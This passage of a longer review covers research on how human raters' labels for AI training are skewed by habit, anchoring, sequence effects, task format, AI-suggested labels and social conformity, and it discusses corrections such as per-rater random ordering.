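*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) discusses habit in people who supply training data. It reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. All participants played as responders, and some learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according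 to the WashU news article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

The people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (2023), an earlier conference paper, describes two experiments with the same game. Participants played 24 rounds, each with $10 to split, half with offers from an AI and half with offers from people. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed those of $3 or less as unfair. In the training groups, the screen showed a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". Participants received a bonus of 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

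In the first experiment, 110 people trained an AI they expected to play against in a later session, while 103 people in a control group were told nothing about training. The trainers accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), but the two groups treated fair offers alike. The test statistics imply a modest gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations on unfair offers.

To test whether those trainers were only trying to get better offers for themselves, the second experiment added a group of 107 people who were training an AI that only others would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 people training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the 101 controls did, and the gaps, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, were larger than in the first experiment. Both training groups also accepted fewer offers of $4, which the researchers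 had classed as fair.

Follow-up versions of the study ruled out some simple explanations. In one, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, researchers told participants that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, and the result was much the same. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the effect also persisted without the webcam icon, which might have made people feel watched.

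The evidence for habit comes from a second session, held two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. The experimenters told participants that their choices in the second session would not train any AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not, and Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new routine "had become habitual".

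### Whether the persistence was a habit

The second session resembles a devaluation test. The game stayed the same, but the experimenters told participants that the training was over. If the extra rejections were meant to make an AI fairer, they no longer served that purpose. But participants could still reject a $2 offer to deny the other player $8, as people who have never heard of AI training often do. The announcement therefore removed at most part of the value of rejecting.

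They also had very little practice. In the 24-round version of the game, a participant saw about twelve unfair offers. De Wit and colleagues could not produce a detectable habit with 99 trials immediately before the test, and the most favourable laboratory result came after a few hundred repetitions. It would be surprising if a dozen decisions formed a habit that lasted for days.

Other explanations require less practice than habit does. Participants may have remembered turning down $3 and wanted to be consistent. The first session may have made them think about what a fair offer is and adopt a stricter standard, which would be a constructed preference that lasted. Some may not have believed that the training had ended. De Wit and colleagues checked for this kind of doubt by asking participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they were that the disconnected wrist was safe.

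Further experiments could separate these explanations. If participants played a different bargaining game on a different screen, a stricter standard of fairness should carry over, but a habit tied to the original screen should weaken. If a random number generator made the offers and nobody else lost money when a participant rejected one, participants who cared about fairness would have little reason to reject offers, but those acting out of habit should keep rejecting them. The distinction would matter to a developer because changing the interface might disrupt a habit but would not remove a rater's views on fairness.

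Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) looked at the motives behind the first-session behaviour in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* Participants trained an AI that would, in a later session, respond to proposals from them or from other people. A selfish participant should have accepted low offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. But across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. The researchers take this as a sign that participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

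That inference is open to doubt, since a person could also reject low offers after careful thought about how an AI ought to behave. Even if the rejections were intuitive, they may not have been habitual, because people can react immediately to an unfair offer the first time they see one and stop reacting that way as soon as their goals change. Kool, one of the researchers, says in the university article that participants "could just be taking the easy way out" and following their ordinary dislike of unfair offers.

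It is also debatable whether the change in behaviour is a bias. Treiman and colleagues take as their baseline how people behave when they are not training an AI. In Treiman's example, drivers take extra care because a self-driving car is learning from them. The car might then be dangerous in a city where other drivers expect everyone to run yellow lights. An AI that has to predict what people do should learn from their ordinary behaviour. But in RLHF, raters judge how an AI should answer, and people who know they are training one may give more relevant judgments than people who don't.

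The problem is harder to avoid when AI systems learn from people's shopping or their conversations with chatbots. Privacy rules increasingly require companies to tell people about such training and obtain their consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) point out that the notice itself may change people's behaviour, and that those who consent may differ from those who refuse.

### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

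Raters can also change their answers for a purpose, as teachers do. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

The researchers told each worker that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In two practice walks, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the best route. On the third walk every dog took the detour. Every worker saw the same first step of that walk, and the researchers compared the feedback they gave for it.

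| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the detour when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punish it otherwise. A habit of punishing detours would have produced similar feedback in all three groups. The labels still violate the assumption of a stable utility, because workers scored the same step positively or negatively depending on what the dog had done before.

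MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, where the policy is the learner's current way of choosing actions. They propose that people judge an action by its advantage:

advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose three routes are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. The middle route has an advantage of about +1 for a dog that nearly always takes the worst route, but about −1 once the dog nearly always takes the best. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage can therefore reward a halfway improvement early on and punish it later. Such a trainer also gives less praise for a good action as it becomes routine, because the action's advantage falls towards zero. Trainers in earlier studies did give less feedback over time, although MacGlashan and colleagues note that fatigue could also explain this.

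The results fit this account only partly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but workers gave it clearly negative feedback. They may have been losing patience with a dog that repeated its mistake. The difference between the alright and good groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment mainly shows that people gave more positive feedback to a dog that had improved. It also does not rule out that workers were simply reacting to the contrast with the earlier walks, a sequence effect that requires no intention to teach.

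If a developer interprets such feedback as a fixed score, the learner may unlearn a good action when the praise stops. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. They used it to teach a small robot five behaviours. Raters who compare two answers to the same prompt are less able to reward progress, because they often don't know which version of a model wrote each answer.

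### Adding habit to the Bradley-Terry model

To see how a habit could affect a reward model, add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β(r(A) − r(B)) + κh))

Here h is +1 if the habit favours A and −1 if it favours B, and κ is the strength of the habit. Suppose β is 1 and A is better by 0.5. Without a habit, the rater chooses A with probability 0.62. If κ is 1, the probability rises to 0.82 when the habit favours A. It falls to 0.38 when the habit favours B, so the rater then labels the worse output as better in most cases.

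The effect on the fitted scores depends on what triggers the habit. Suppose the rater tends to pick the answer on the left and the software randomises the sides. A appears on the left half the time, so the rater chooses it in about 60% of comparisons. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap as about 0.40 instead of 0.5. With a much stronger habit (κ = 3), the estimate shrinks to about 0.09, but A stays ahead however strong the habit is. A developer who records the sides can correct the estimate. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.5 when it is on the left and −0.5 when it is on the right. Their midpoint is the true gap of 0.5, and half the difference between them is κ.

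Randomising the sides does not help if the rater tends to pick the longer answer, because A has the same length on either side. If A is longer, the fitted gap is 1.5, three times the true one. If B is longer, the gap is −0.5, and the worse output gets the higher score. If many raters have this habit, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher.

The labels cannot show whether κ reflects a habit, a taste or a shortcut, since all three could produce the same percentages. There is little direct evidence on this. The participants studied by Treiman and colleagues made decisions about small sums of money, and the workers in the dog experiment had only just learned the task. Neither group had spent months comparing AI answers under one set of guidelines.

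A devaluation test for experienced raters would be fairly simple. A developer could take raters from a project that rewarded longer answers, tell them that length no longer counts, and check that they understood. The raters would then compare pairs of equally good answers, without feedback. With κ at 1, they would pick the longer answer 73% of the time. If they had been following the old guidelines deliberately, that rate should fall to around 50%, or to the rate among newcomers given the new rule. If they had formed a habit, it should stay well above the newcomers' rate and be higher for raters who had spent longer on the old project.

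## Anchoring on earlier items, question format and suggested labels

A rater's judgment can shift because of something they saw a few seconds earlier, such as the previous item, the previous question, or a label the software has already filled in. These influences are easier to study than habits, which build up over weeks or months of work, because an experimenter can change the order of the items or the suggested label and leave everything else the same.

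### Anchoring, contrast and the gambler's fallacy

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The two groups' typical estimates differed by 20 percentage points. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a study of anchoring in language models, uses this gap as its human benchmark. The anchoring index is the gap between the estimates divided by the gap between the anchors, here 20/55 or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) puts the human baseline at about 0.49 and notes that people anchor substantially even when they know part of the answer.

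The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so any pull towards it is an error. But earlier items and suggested labels can be informative. A rater who has seen fifty answers has a better idea of what a good one looks like, and an unsure rater may be right to rely on a suggestion from a reliable AI system. According to *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, researchers who want to separate bias from sensible use of information need items on which people's knowledge varies by degrees.

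A sequence effect occurs when earlier items, or the answers given to them, influence the current answer. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) lists three explanations and the correlation each would produce between successive labels.

| Explanation | What the rater does | Correlation with the previous label |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring and assimilation | Starts from the previous score and notices how alike the two items are | Positive |
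| Contrast | Judges an item more harshly after a good one and more kindly after a bad one | Negative |
| Gambler's fallacy | Expects the labels to alternate, so a "true" makes another "true" seem less likely | Negative |

Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both push a rating away from the previous one, so the sign of the effect alone can't distinguish them. In principle, contrast should grow with how good or bad the last item was, while the gambler's fallacy should grow with the length of a run of identical labels.

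### Measuring the effect of the previous label

Two neighbouring items may get similar labels simply because they are of similar quality. Mathur and colleagues therefore held expert judgment fixed in a regression:

present label = a + b × previous label + c × expert label + noise

If raters judge each item on its own merits, b should be zero. The researchers fitted the equation to existing datasets in which paid online workers had labelled items in batches. Every worker on a batch saw the items in the same order. For true-or-false labels, the researchers used the logistic version, which predicts the log-odds of "true", and added a control for how often each rater chose "true" overall.

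One dataset asked whether a second sentence follows from a first (textual entailment). Another described two events and asked which came first. Among all raters, b was −0.10 for entailment and +0.20 for event order, and neither differed significantly from zero. (The paper's prose describes both as negative.) After the researchers excluded people who had given every item in a batch the same label, b was −0.19 for entailment and −0.51 for event order, and both were significant. With these coefficients, a rater who would label an item "true" half the time after a "false" would label it "true" about 45% of the time after a "true" in the entailment task, and about 37% of the time in the event-order task.

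Excluding raters who never varied their labels probably exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it also removes the longest runs of identical labels. But b was similarly negative among raters who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, and the exclusion is unlikely to account for all of a coefficient as large as −0.5.

In a third dataset, people rated news headlines for six emotions and for positivity. No single emotion showed a significant sequence effect. The pooled coefficient was −0.03, and it disappeared among raters whose scores tracked the experts'. The researchers suggest that the format protected these ratings from sequence effects, because raters answered six other questions between one anger rating and the next.

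The translation data showed the opposite pattern. Raters used a 100-point slider to judge how well a machine translation captured the meaning of a reference translation, in batches of 100 sentences. The coefficient was 0.030 for good raters, 0.037 for moderate ones and 0.192 for those whose work had failed quality checks. For good raters, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, which is consistent with people getting used to the scale. It did not fall in this way for raters who had failed the checks.

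A coefficient of 0.03 is tiny, but it probably understates the part of the effect that raters shared. The researchers had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average of at least 15 raters instead. Those raters had all seen the sentences in the same order, so the average already included any shift that the order caused in all of them.

A simpler comparison by Mathur and colleagues avoids this problem. They grouped the translations by whether the preceding one had scored low, middling or high. The order was random, so translations that followed a good one should have been no better on average than those that followed a bad one. With one rater per translation, those that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher. Averaging five raters' scores reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging fifteen reduced it to 0.12. Independent errors would have shrunk by nearly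 three quarters with fifteen raters, so most of the gap came from a bias the raters shared.

The researchers do not expect the bias to change which translation system ranks first, because each system's sentences appeared at random points in the batches. But it distorts the scores of individual translations, which matter when developers use them to train another program. Anyone who controls the order could also exploit the bias by placing a favoured system's output after good translations.

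None of these datasets contains comparisons of AI answers. The event-order task is the closest, because raters repeatedly pick one of two options. After choosing the answer on the left three times in a row, a rater comparing AI answers might similarly be more likely to choose the one on the right.

### A separate random order for each rater

Most projects already shuffle their items, but shuffling once and giving everyone the result doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a rater's score for an item is

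score = quality + b × score of the item before it + noise

If all raters see the items in the same order, each item follows the same one for everyone, so averaging the ratings removes the noise but not the middle term. If each rater gets a separate random order, the same item follows a good item for some raters and a bad one for others. The middle term then averages to roughly the same constant for every item, which does not change the ranking.

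Suppose a good preceding item adds 0.06 standard deviations to a score and a bad one subtracts 0.06, which gives the gap of 0.12. If all raters see the same order, an item that follows a bad one stays 0.06 too low however many people rate it. If 15 raters each see a separate order, the typical error from this source is 0.06/√15, or about 0.015, and it shrinks further with more raters. Mathur and colleagues recommend using separate orders, which costs almost nothing.

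Shuffling doesn't reduce the error in an item with only one label, although across a large dataset such errors no longer correlate with particular outputs. It also can't correct for the make-up of the batch. If every answer in a batch is excellent, raters may become stricter whatever the order.

### Scoring on a scale the rater is still learning

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, studied this kind of adjustment with a task that has a right answer. They recruited 240 online workers and showed each one five circles of different sizes, one at a time. For each circle, the worker had to say which tenth of the group it belonged to, from the smallest 10% to the largest 10%, without knowing what was still to come or being able to go back. Accurate answers earned a bonus. Two workers saw each of the 120 possible orders.

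Workers gave early circles similar scores because they avoided the ends of the scale in case something more extreme followed. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Going first therefore hurts a good performer and helps a bad one. Even the first circle's score depended on its size, so workers already had some expectations, perhaps from the examples in the instructions or the size of their screens.

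In another experiment, 50 workers each rated the size of ten circles, and the last five were always the five largest. One group saw the five smallest circles first and gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. The other group saw the large circles twice and gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second. The groups' ratings of the last five circles therefore differed by more than two points, a contrast effect that appeared even in a simple judgment of size.

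A rater in an Estonian project described a similar effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, at 0.58 and 0.42, although raters had disagreed strongly on most of these texts. In an interview, one rater suspected that after several subjective texts in a row they had begun to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. The rater may be wrong about the cause, but the account fits the circle experiments.

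Wang and Pananjady also checked whether order could reverse a ranking. They showed 50 workers five circles in an order where the size ranks were 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, with 1 the smallest. The last circle was larger than the first, but it followed three bigger ones. At the end, 25 workers correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them had given scores that did not reflect this, so poor memory can't explain those 16 cases. When the researchers swapped the first and last circles, so that the contrast with the three bigger ones favoured the right answer, 47 of 50 workers both remembered and scored the pair correctly.

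### An algorithm that corrects for order

If raters score each item against those they have already seen, the scores can be converted back. Wang and Pananjady assume that the score of the item in position t is

score = r / (t + 1) + noise

Here r is the item's rank among the first t items, counting from the worst. The first item always gets about 1/2, since there is nothing to compare it with. The second gets about 1/3 if it is worse than the first and 2/3 if it is better. The researchers prove that this is the best a rater can do to minimise the squared error in the final ranks when every order is equally likely, so a conscientious rater would produce the bias too.

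The correction builds a ranked list by adding items in the order they arrived. For each item, the algorithm finds the rank r that brings r/(t + 1) closest to the reported score, then inserts the item at that rank. The following example applies the correction to noise-free scores for the five circles in the memory experiment.

| Circle | True rank | Score | Place in the list | List so far, smallest first |
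|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | A |
| B | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | A, B |
| C | 4 | 3/4 | 3 | A, B, C |
| D | 5 | 4/5 | 4 | A, B, C, D |
| E | 2 | 2/6 | 2 | A, E, B, C, D |

Sorting by raw score would put E (0.33) below A (0.5). The algorithm treats E's score as "second smallest of five" and recovers the true order.

To account for experienced raters, a second version of the algorithm assumes that the rater has already seen a number of imaginary items. The larger this number, the less the algorithm changes the raw scores.

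The results on real ratings were mixed. For the 240 workers, who between them saw every possible order, the raw scores did well and the algorithm over-corrected, especially when it assumed little prior experience. In the other two experiments, the algorithm did better than the raw scores when given a suitable number of imaginary items, but the researchers had chosen the orders in those experiments to provoke errors. They recommend using the algorithm to flag doubtful cases for a second look, not to replace the scores.

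A developer would also have to know which sequence effect was present. The algorithm corrects for contrast, so it raises the scores of items that follow good ones. The translation raters had already scored such items too high, so the correction would have increased the error. Giving each rater a separate random order works with either effect, so it is safer when several people can rate each item. The algorithm is more useful for a single competition or interview round, where everyone has to watch the same sequence.

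### One task in five formats

Raters also react to how the software arranges its questions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task. All versions used the same 3,000 tweets and definitions, and each tweet received three labels per version.

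| Version | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen, tick any that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

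The share of items labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth version than in the first. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common format because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators using the single screen can also answer both questions at once by choosing "neither", whereas separate screens require an answer to each.

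In the last two versions, raters applied a label less often when it came second. They may have been tired by then, as the researchers suggest. They may also have compared the second question with the first, and seen less need for a stronger term when they had just called a tweet offensive. An earlier experiment led by Jacob Beck in 2022, which Kern and colleagues recount, found a larger difference. Raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites further work from 2024, also led by Beck, as evidence that presentation order affects how people label.

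The differences carried over modestly to trained models. Kern and colleagues trained a separate language model on the labels from each version and tested each model on labels from every version. For offensive language, the model trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79 to 80% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on offensive tweets and its accuracy on inoffensive ones. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from other versions.

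Hate speech has no agreed true rate, so no one can say which of the five percentages is right. If a true rate exists, at least four of the formats introduce an error that more raters would not remove. Otherwise, the format partly determines what counts as hate speech in the resulting data. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that AI judges' labels also change with the wording of the prompt, so using them does not avoid the problem.

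### Labels made by correcting a program

To save time, projects often let software fill in the labels and ask people to correct them. Linguists have done this for decades with parsers, programs that mark the grammatical structure of a sentence. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested how this affects the labels. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student corrected the output of the Turbo parser, another corrected the output of the RBG parser, and a third corrected labels that a fourth had made from scratch. The students did not know where the labels had come from.

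The researchers then measured both parsers against all three sets of corrected labels. Each figure is the share of words that a parser linked to the right word with the right kind of link.

| Reference labels | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a person's labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

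The two parsers scored equally well against the human-based labels, but each scored higher than the other against labels students made by correcting its own output. If the students had corrected every mistake, all three sets of labels would have been nearly the same and neither parser would have had an advantage. The human-based labels are not free of anchoring either, since a student made them by correcting someone else's work.

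The remaining student judged the cases in which the sets differed, without knowing which set each label came from. The judges preferred the human-based label to the parser-based one 57 to 64% of the time, so the anchoring had made the labels worse. Most of the decline in quality came from mistakes particular to one parser. When a student had approved a label that only one parser proposed, judges preferred the human alternative in 74 to 85% of cases, compared with 52 to 58% when both parsers had proposed it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing raters a label only where several parsers agree, and having them label the rest from scratch.

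### AI suggestions in a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on a task with fewer right answers than grammar, where rules can settle most disputes. In the experiment, 410 raters made over 7,000 annotations. They read quotes from recorded community conversations, most of them about vaccination in New York, and marked which themes applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal". The New York quotes had 20 possible labels, and five people rated each quote.

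A control group worked unaided. Other raters saw labels chosen by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. These labels appeared as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the answer form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1 and with quotes from Boston.

Raters took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds on each New York quote, compared with 54 seconds for raters without them. Part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Raters with suggestions also felt more confident on these quotes and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as raters without suggestions, so they were still reading.

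The suggestions moved the raters' labels much closer to GPT-4's. A majority of the five raters chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81 to 87% when they worked with them. All five raters chose a proposed label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the form had already highlighted it. Unaided raters applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 quotes, while raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text applied it to 19. A researcher using the second set of labels could draw a different conclusion about why people in New York got vaccinated.

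The AI also appeared to be much better at the task. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the right labels a system finds with how many of its labels are right. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided raters and 0.79 against raters who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Only the human labels used as the answer key had changed, so a developer who tests a model against such labels is partly measuring how well it agrees with its own suggestions.

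Schroeder and colleagues note that agreement between raters necessarily rises when they all see the same suggestions, so it is no longer a sign of quality. Some projects still rely on this agreement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two raters reviewed an AI's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 texts and agreed with the AI, and with each other, 70 to 80% of the time. The team then tried hiding the AI's labels, but went back to showing them for the remaining 160 texts.

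### What people catch when they check an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues wanted to know when people notice a wrong suggestion. For each of ten tables from company reports, their 2,784 participants checked a greenhouse gas emissions figure that was correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They varied whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether participants who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

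Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a clear difference. Raters who had just seen the AI fail three times were no better at catching its later mistakes. When raters had to type in the right figure, they rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Accuracy was slightly higher with the extra work in a simple comparison (68% against 66%) and no different once the researchers controlled for other factors, although the paper's abstract presents the drop in rejections as a loss of engagement.

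Performance varied more with participants' attitudes. Some participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, so it does not show that making raters more suspicious would improve their work.

Whether raters caught an error depended most on its kind. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. In one table, a correct suggestion looked wrong to non-experts, and only 21% of raters handled it correctly. Raters didn't approve everything, and their failures seem to owe as much to the difficulty of the task as to deference. The study can't show how much was deference, because no group worked without suggestions.

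The 31% is the most worrying figure for AI training, because when most raters accept the same wrong suggestion, a majority vote confirms it. Human checking would then remove the obvious mistakes and leave the ones that take expertise to detect.

### When suggestions improve the labels

A good suggestion can also correct a rater. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their authors, an AI found examples that people had missed, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" for the label "vegetarian". Raters in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment may have moved towards GPT-4's labels partly for the same reason, since an unaided rater with 20 labels to consider can easily forget one that applies.

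*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) provides the strongest evidence for this view. The researchers asked 21 students whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned the government's pandemic measures, or were unrelated to them. Unaided students matched the experts' labels 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. Agreement between students, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.48 to 0.78. The students still rejected over a quarter of all suggestions, and did not become more trusting in the second round.

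These students clearly did not accept every suggestion, but their gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The researchers measured it on 60 of the 200 tweets used to train the model, where 97% of the suggestions were right. A student who accepted them all would have scored higher than the group's 91%. On expert-labelled tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time, and the researchers do not report how accurate the students were when the suggestions were that unreliable. They also dropped one student who had accepted almost every suggestion at less than a second per tweet, which is sensible quality control but removes the clearest case of the behaviour under study.

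Suggested labels can make individual raters more accurate and still make their combined label less accurate. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time when working alone, 95% with a correct suggestion and 40% with a wrong one. Suppose also that 80% of suggestions are correct and that raters' errors are otherwise independent.

| Number of raters per item | Majority right without suggestions | Majority right with suggestions |
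|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The AI's suggested labels help a great deal when each item has one rater, barely matter with five, and do harm with a hundred. A crowd that large would have outvoted its members' individual errors, but with suggestions it repeats the AI's errors instead. A developer with a small budget could reasonably use suggestions if they are accurate and their mistakes don't follow a pattern that the reward model would learn.

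Anchoring and improvement can therefore both raise agreement, and a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. Where a right answer exists, the developer can plant wrong suggestions among the real ones and compare the results with those of unaided raters on the same items. The answer key must come from people who never saw the suggestions, and the AI must not have trained on it.

The design that Berzak and colleagues used is better suited to subjective tasks without an answer key. A developer would show one group of raters suggestions from one AI and another group suggestions from a different AI. The two groups' labels should move closer together if both sets of suggestions help people see what is in the text, whereas each group's labels should move towards its own AI's if the raters are anchored. Schroeder and colleagues collected labels of this kind with GPT-4 and Llama, but their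 main results compare each model only with the labels that its own suggestions influenced. Even convergence would not prove that the suggestions helped, because two AIs can make the same mistake. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other better (an F1 score of 0.62) than either matched the unaided raters' labels.

*WhoSaidIt* showed raters the AI's labels only after they had recorded their own. This keeps an independent human label for every item and makes each later change visible. Other raters can then judge whether the changes improved the labels, without knowing which version came first.

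## Conformity among raters

Raters may also conform to other people's answers, either because they think those people know better or because they want their approval. Conformity therefore depends on whose answer it is, whereas even a number on a wheel of fortune can anchor an estimate.

Most people who rate AI answers work alone and never see each other's labels. They can still conform, because a rater who earns more by agreeing with the others has a reason to guess their labels and match them.

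### Two reasons to follow other people

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, separated two forms of conformity. Informational influence leads a person to accept another's answer "as evidence about reality". Normative influence leads a person to do what others expect, perhaps without believing the answer is right. A rater who is unsure about a medical answer may follow three colleagues because they probably know something. Another rater may follow them to avoid an argument, even though he is sure they are wrong. Paying raters for agreement works like normative influence, since it gives them a reason to report the expected answer whatever they think of it.

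The two forms are hard to separate in the most famous conformity experiment, which Asch (1955) described for a general audience in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Groups of seven to nine male students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for the experimenter, and they gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 18 rounds. People answering alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 real participants went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

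One opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%) and three produced nearly the full effect (31.8%). One ally who answered correctly cut errors by three quarters. Some of those who yielded had decided the rest of the group must be right, while some did not want to spoil the experimenter's results.

Deutsch and Gerard varied the set-up to measure normative influence. Each student faced three opponents, real or simulated. The design implies that there were 24 rigged rounds.

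| Condition | Average errors that followed the group |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous, behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

Anonymity reduced conformity only modestly, perhaps because some students did not realise that their answers were anonymous. More surprisingly, the prize doubled the errors, even though every wrong answer counted against the group and following a wrong majority could only hurt its chances. Seven of the 15 students in the prize condition mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. A bonus for a team's accuracy could therefore make raters conform more, although this prediction is based on groups of only 13 to 15 students.

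In other versions, students wrote down their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, and the average fell to between 1.4 and 2.5 errors. Writing it privately on an erasable pad reduced errors less than writing it on paper.

### One extra vote on a comment

Asch's students faced a unanimous group and an easy question. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested a much weaker influence on real ratings. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where readers vote comments up or down and can see the current score. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive an up-vote, a down-vote or no added vote.

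According to MIT News, the next reader was 32% more likely to up-vote a comment given an extra up-vote, and the comment's final rating was 25% higher on average. An extra down-vote also led to more down-votes, but other readers cancelled them out by voting the comment up. The extra up-vote had an effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or light entertainment.

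A higher score might have changed who voted rather than what anyone thought. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, Taylor (2013) says the team checked this by following the same users over time. They found that the extra votes drew more people to vote, but not noticeably different kinds of people. The share of up-votes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

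The random assignment makes this strong evidence that earlier ratings influence later ones, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Duncan Watts, a researcher who has run similar experiments, asked whether the positive tilt was peculiar to this site. Its readers were also unpaid volunteers who could skip any comment. A labelling platform would come closest to these conditions if it showed raters the average score so far. Draws and colleagues warn against this in a checklist in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), which has developers check whether their task gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation of the items".

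### Estimates that converge without improving

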